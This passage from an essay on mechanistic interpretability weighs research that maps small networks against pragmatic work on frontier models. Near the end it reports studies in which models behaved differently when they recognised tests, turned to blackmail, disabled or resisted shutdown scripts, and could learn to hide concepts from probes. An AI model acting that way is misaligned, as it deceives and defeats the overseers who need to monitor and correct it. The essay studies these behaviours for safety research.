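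This test is realistic because the teams couldn't adjust their explanations to fit a known answer. It doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, since the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. The teams also studied the model directly, so the test doesn't show whether a mechanism found in a small network would have helped. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident, because the training data contain documents that explain it.

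### When several explanations fit the same network

Before applying an explanation of a small network to a larger one, researchers need to know that it is the right explanation for the small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether common standards of evidence lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

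They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to describe each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, consistent with the neurons' activity. They found about 536 such explanations per circuit on average and 45,543 in total, most of them incompatible with one another. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for matches in the network. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

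The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. This gives some hope for language models, which perform many tasks. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

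Many of these explanations would probably fail stricter tests, such as Bushnaq's rule about removing unneeded pieces in any combination. A circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right outputs when run alone, even if the full network did not depend on it.

Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. That is reasonable for someone who only cares about the small network. It is much less reasonable for someone who wants to apply an explanation to a larger network, because explanations that agree about the small network can make different predictions about the larger one. Testing those predictions on the larger network can help researchers choose between the explanations.

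### Two claims against the list

The table below scores two claims against these kinds of evidence. The first is that induction heads drive in-context learning in large language models. The second is that language models add using the Clock, the same algorithm the modular addition network uses.

| Evidence | Induction heads drive in-context learning | Language models add with the Clock |
|---|---|---|
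| Recurrence across sizes | Strong for the heads themselves, but their role in few-shot learning shrinks | Several models have the circles, but there is no systematic series of sizes |
| Advance predictions | Partial: small models supplied a test that heads in large models passed | Weak: toy networks suggested waves, but not which periods |
| Interventions | Strong in small models, mixed above a billion parameters | Mixed: moving the circles often changes the answer, but deleting them does little harm |
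| Unfamiliar inputs | Good for copying random tokens, weaker for few-shot learning | Good for the circles, which also control answers about weekdays and months |
| Unexplained part | Large for few-shot learning | Large: researchers dispute how models combine the numbers |

In both cases, the evidence supports only a modest version of the claim. There is good evidence on most of Trott's axes that induction heads in large models correspond to those in two-layer networks. The evidence that these heads drive in-context learning is stronger for predictions late in a long text than for few-shot learning.

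The evidence for arithmetic is weaker. On Trott's axes, the circles in language models are an imperfect configurational match because their periods differ. Saying that a model uses the Clock is a claim about function, and it is true only if the model combines the circles by one rule that works for every pair of numbers.

Researchers could test this with a prediction about a model that nobody has examined. If the model applies one rule to every pair of numbers, damaging a circle should affect most pairs about equally. If it relies on partial rules, the errors should cluster around particular pairs. The Goodfire result is a reason to run this test on the model itself rather than on a transcoder, which might produce the special cases on its own.

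## Should researchers finish the small maps first?

Researchers disagree about how much more effort to spend on toy networks, which have so far supported only modest conclusions about language models. Supporters of "ambitious" interpretability want to understand networks completely, and many would start with small ones. Supporters of "pragmatic" interpretability would rather work on current models and settle for whatever understanding solves a given problem. Neel Nanda, who led the work on the modular addition network, is now one of the best-known pragmatists.

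### The case for starting small

ARC thinks ambitious researchers have spent too much time partly understanding very complex models and too little fully understanding slightly complex ones. It argues that networks with a few hundred weights probably have to become easy to understand before anyone can understand a model with billions. ARC suspects that people neglected this work partly because they could not agree on what counts as an explanation. Hilton (2026) made the same case in an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, and proposed matching sampling as a practical intermediate target.

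Gao would start with much larger networks. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao imagines an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which had over 100 million weights. Weight-sparse training is too expensive for frontier models, but Gao expects studying an interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. For example, they might find patterns that recur throughout the model and use them to design cheaper methods.

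Gao compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets programmers see what a program is doing at each step. Without one, they print out a few values at a time and guess, often from wrong assumptions. Gao also wants knowledge that will outlast current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

According to Gao, progress towards full understanding can also be measured. One test replaces a feature's real activations with those predicted from a written description, and checks whether the model still performs well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, so Gao suggests using weaker tests now and tightening them as methods improve.

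Other defenders of small networks appeal to the history of science. Gregor Mendel worked out rules of heredity from peas, whose traits were easy to isolate and count. The cancer researcher Judah Folkman found drugs that cured tumours in mice, and he limited his claims to mice. Drugs based on the same idea, cutting off a tumour's blood supply, later reached many patients.

Mendel and Folkman are good examples of learning from simple systems, but neither finished a map. Mendel followed a handful of traits and could ignore the rest of the plant. Folkman didn't need a complete account of a mouse, and other researchers still had to test the drugs on people. The worm is a closer parallel because its anatomists tried to map everything, but their map left most of its behaviour unexplained.

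### Why Nanda's team changed course

Nanda told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in 2025 that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. That December, he and the rest of Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They were disappointed with their own and others' progress. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and when researchers removed one part of a model, other parts compensated. Models had also begun to reason at length and use outside tools, which made their behaviour much harder to trace than the choice of a single token.

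The team now organises its work around proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for problems researchers expect to face with future ones. The team tries the simplest methods first, including changing the prompt, and develops new methods only if those fail.

This approach came partly from frustration with work on sparse autoencoders. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls spending the first half of 2024 making them reconstruct activations more accurately, without learning much about whether they were useful. The team found out only when it tried them on practical tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

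The team is especially wary of toy networks, and even of GPT-2 small, because it thinks researchers can too easily spend their time on quirks that won't appear in frontier models. It still thinks such projects can be worthwhile if they are convincingly linked to an important problem, and it calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several".

One reader objected that nobody can plan breakthroughs this way, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, let alone promised results within ten years. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. But it expects that too many already do, because they enjoy it.

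This seems to contradict ARC's complaint about neglect, but both could be right. Many researchers may be doing curiosity-driven work while very few try to map a small network completely. Neither side has counted how many do each, and Nanda's team admits the balance is hard to judge.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects instead that proxy tasks reward the wrong work. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, and under the pragmatic approach it has to compete with methods that skip that effort. Projects then survive if they score well, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding. This is a real risk, although Nanda's team counts some tests of understanding as proxy tasks, such as predicting what an intervention will do or looking for a goal that someone else has hidden in a model. By contrast, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) credits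 the pragmatic approach with avoiding the known mistake of treating good reconstruction or sparsity as evidence that a method has found the model's real structure.

### Can an explanation be both complete and short?

Some critics doubt that the ambitious goal is possible. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and a co-author point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. Interpretability researchers want an explanation that captures such a model but is short enough for a person to grasp, perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could do that, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that worked just as well. A shorter description has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

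Hendrycks and a co-author would rather study models from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without following each molecule of air. They recommend representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them to change a model's behaviour. Hendrycks helped develop this method, so the recommendation is not neutral.

The weather comparison also omits that meteorologists can ignore molecules because they have reliable equations for how air behaves in bulk. Nobody has equations like that for language models, though some researchers are looking for them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proposes a theory of training called "learning mechanics" and suggests that it could help interpretability researchers by testing their assumptions and explaining how circuits form.

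Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers such doubts by arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people designed them and they are closed and deterministic, and that biologists have not given up. This is a good reason to expect fewer missing measurements than in biology, but it doesn't show that a short explanation exists. Even supporters of the field treat that as unproved. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for example, argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true.

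The same disagreement came up in the comments on Gao's post, where one reader asked what "full human understanding" would allow a person to do. The reader argued that it can't mean answering any question about a model from memory, because a model contains more detail than anyone can remember. Perhaps the person could look up the details relevant to each question. But to be certain of the answer, they would again have to check everything, in case some hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes it.

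That leaves answers that are well supported but not certain. The reader had once been more hopeful about getting these, but now thought that compensating parts made them hard to get too. And if ambitious researchers would accept such answers, the reader saw no reason to call their work ambitious rather than pragmatic. Still, the reader liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted them to continue, partly because they seemed more likely to apply to very different AI systems in future.

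Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether each small region of a model's inputs might have its own explanation, with no single explanation covering them all. The six wedges of ARC's ten-weight network are a mild example of this. ARC hopes to work around such problems by having an algorithm, not a person, use the explanation.

Hendrycks's argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that one person could hold a complete explanation of a frontier model in mind. It is much weaker against explanations that people consult a piece at a time, or that only a computer reads. It doesn't apply to toy networks, since some of them have short explanations, but it is a reason to doubt that explanations of larger models will be as short.

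Hendrycks and his co-author also say that interpretability has produced almost nothing in over a decade. They describe maps highlighting the "important" parts of an image, which barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network, and a neuron in the language model BERT whose apparent meaning vanished on different text. Most of their examples are attempts to partly understand fairly large networks, so ARC could cite the same failures as a reason to start with smaller ones.

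### Is finishing the small networks a prerequisite?

If the goal is to fully explain any language model, ARC's argument is convincing, because a method that could do that should also work on a tiny network with a much easier task. But training may squeeze a calculation into so few neurons that it becomes harder to understand than the same calculation in a larger model. Researchers might then understand how a language model finds the second-largest number but not how ARC's 432-weight network does it. Nobody seems to have tested this possibility.

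But ARC's argument is only about full understanding, so it doesn't require researchers to finish each size before they try the next. One reader of Gao's post proposed working in that order, from one-layer models to two layers and then four. The history of induction heads suggests that this would be too strict. Researchers looked for them in much larger models without waiting for a complete account of the small ones. Potts credits their discovery, which came from an unfinished map of a small network, with helping engineers improve state space models, an alternative to transformers for building language models.

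Small networks could also help researchers work out how much the messy parts of a network matter, a problem that Nanda's team has set aside. The team suspects that every network has some readable structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. It attributes the field's successes to the readable structure and would accept methods that ignore the messy rules or limit the harm they can do. ARC's 432-weight network seems to have the same two parts. If researchers can't work out how much its unexplained neurons matter, they have little chance of doing so for the messy part of a frontier model.

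This is a good reason for some people to work on small networks, but not for everyone else to wait, especially if partial understanding of large models is already useful.

### What has partial understanding achieved?

In August 2025, Potts could not point to a clear case of interpretability making AI safer. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour. OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt and, as far as the public knows, did not need to find a circuit.

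A better example came within months, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers computed a steering vector, which is the difference between the model's activations on a prompt describing a test and on one describing a real conversation. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

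Nanda's team treats this as the example for pragmatic work to follow. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of Sonnet 4.5, and the method that worked best used a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of effort. In the talk, Nanda said that pursuing near-complete understanding had been useless in this case.

However, the result is less certain because the researchers did not know exactly what the vector did. The vector might have contained something related to misbehaviour as well as to tests, and so caused some of the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Nanda's team doubts this but says researchers need to check for it. A later Anthropic experiment gave a similar result by another method. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026), researchers suppressed every concept they could find that related to a scenario being fake, and Sonnet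 4.5's rate of blackmail rose from 0% to 7%.

Anthropic's tests of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, show further problems with partial understanding. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, but Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody could say whether the researchers had removed nearly all of that awareness or hardly any. In another test, the researchers blocked features for security risks and unsafe code, expecting the model to behave more cautiously. It became more aggressive, probably because it had been using those features to recognise and avoid risks. A better account of the circuit might have predicted this.

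Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without access to its internals. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. The explanation may not hold for every model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

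Partial understanding has therefore produced useful results without any finished small maps. It is harder to say whether it will keep doing so. One reader of Gao's post argued that many pragmatic methods find a warning signal and then push the model to reduce it, which also rewards the model for hiding it. Astral Codex Ten describes the same weakness in probes, which check a model's activations for a particular concept. If training penalises a model whenever a probe detects the concept, the model may learn to store it elsewhere. The reader hoped that deeper understanding would let researchers fix the cause instead, and thought such a fix might be harder to evade. That is plausible, but nobody understands a frontier model well enough to test it.

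### How the research programmes compare

The choice is wider than ambitious or pragmatic. Barez and colleagues compare six approaches, which they call orientations:

| Orientation | Main aim | Time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve safety problems without complete understanding | Short | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Understand a model's mechanisms completely | Long | Low | High |
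| Developmental | Explain how mechanisms form in training | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and shape behaviour through training | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Use AI systems to do the analysis | Short | Medium | Low |

These ratings are the survey's judgements, not measurements. The most questionable is the "high" for ambitious interpretability's robustness to deception. A complete account of a model would reveal any deceptive goal, but nobody has one for any language model, so the rating describes what the approach would offer if it succeeded. Barez and colleagues themselves say the approach's results come mainly from small, controlled settings, and that it is unclear whether those results transfer to frontier models.

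Barez and colleagues recommend pragmatic work to teams that need safety measures soon, and ambitious work to teams whose long-term goal is to guarantee that a model has no harmful behaviour. The approaches can also overlap. Weight-sparse transformers, for example, make a practical change to a model's design with the aim of understanding it completely. Barez and colleagues leave open how the field should divide its money and people.

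None of the main advocates appears to have changed sides during 2026, but their standards are more similar than their labels suggest. Hilton judges a method by whether it reaches a numerical score, and Nanda's team would accept complicated reverse-engineering if it produced results on a task. They still disagree about which networks to test. Hilton would try a new method on ARC's 432-weight network, while Nanda's team would probably want it to work on a current language model.
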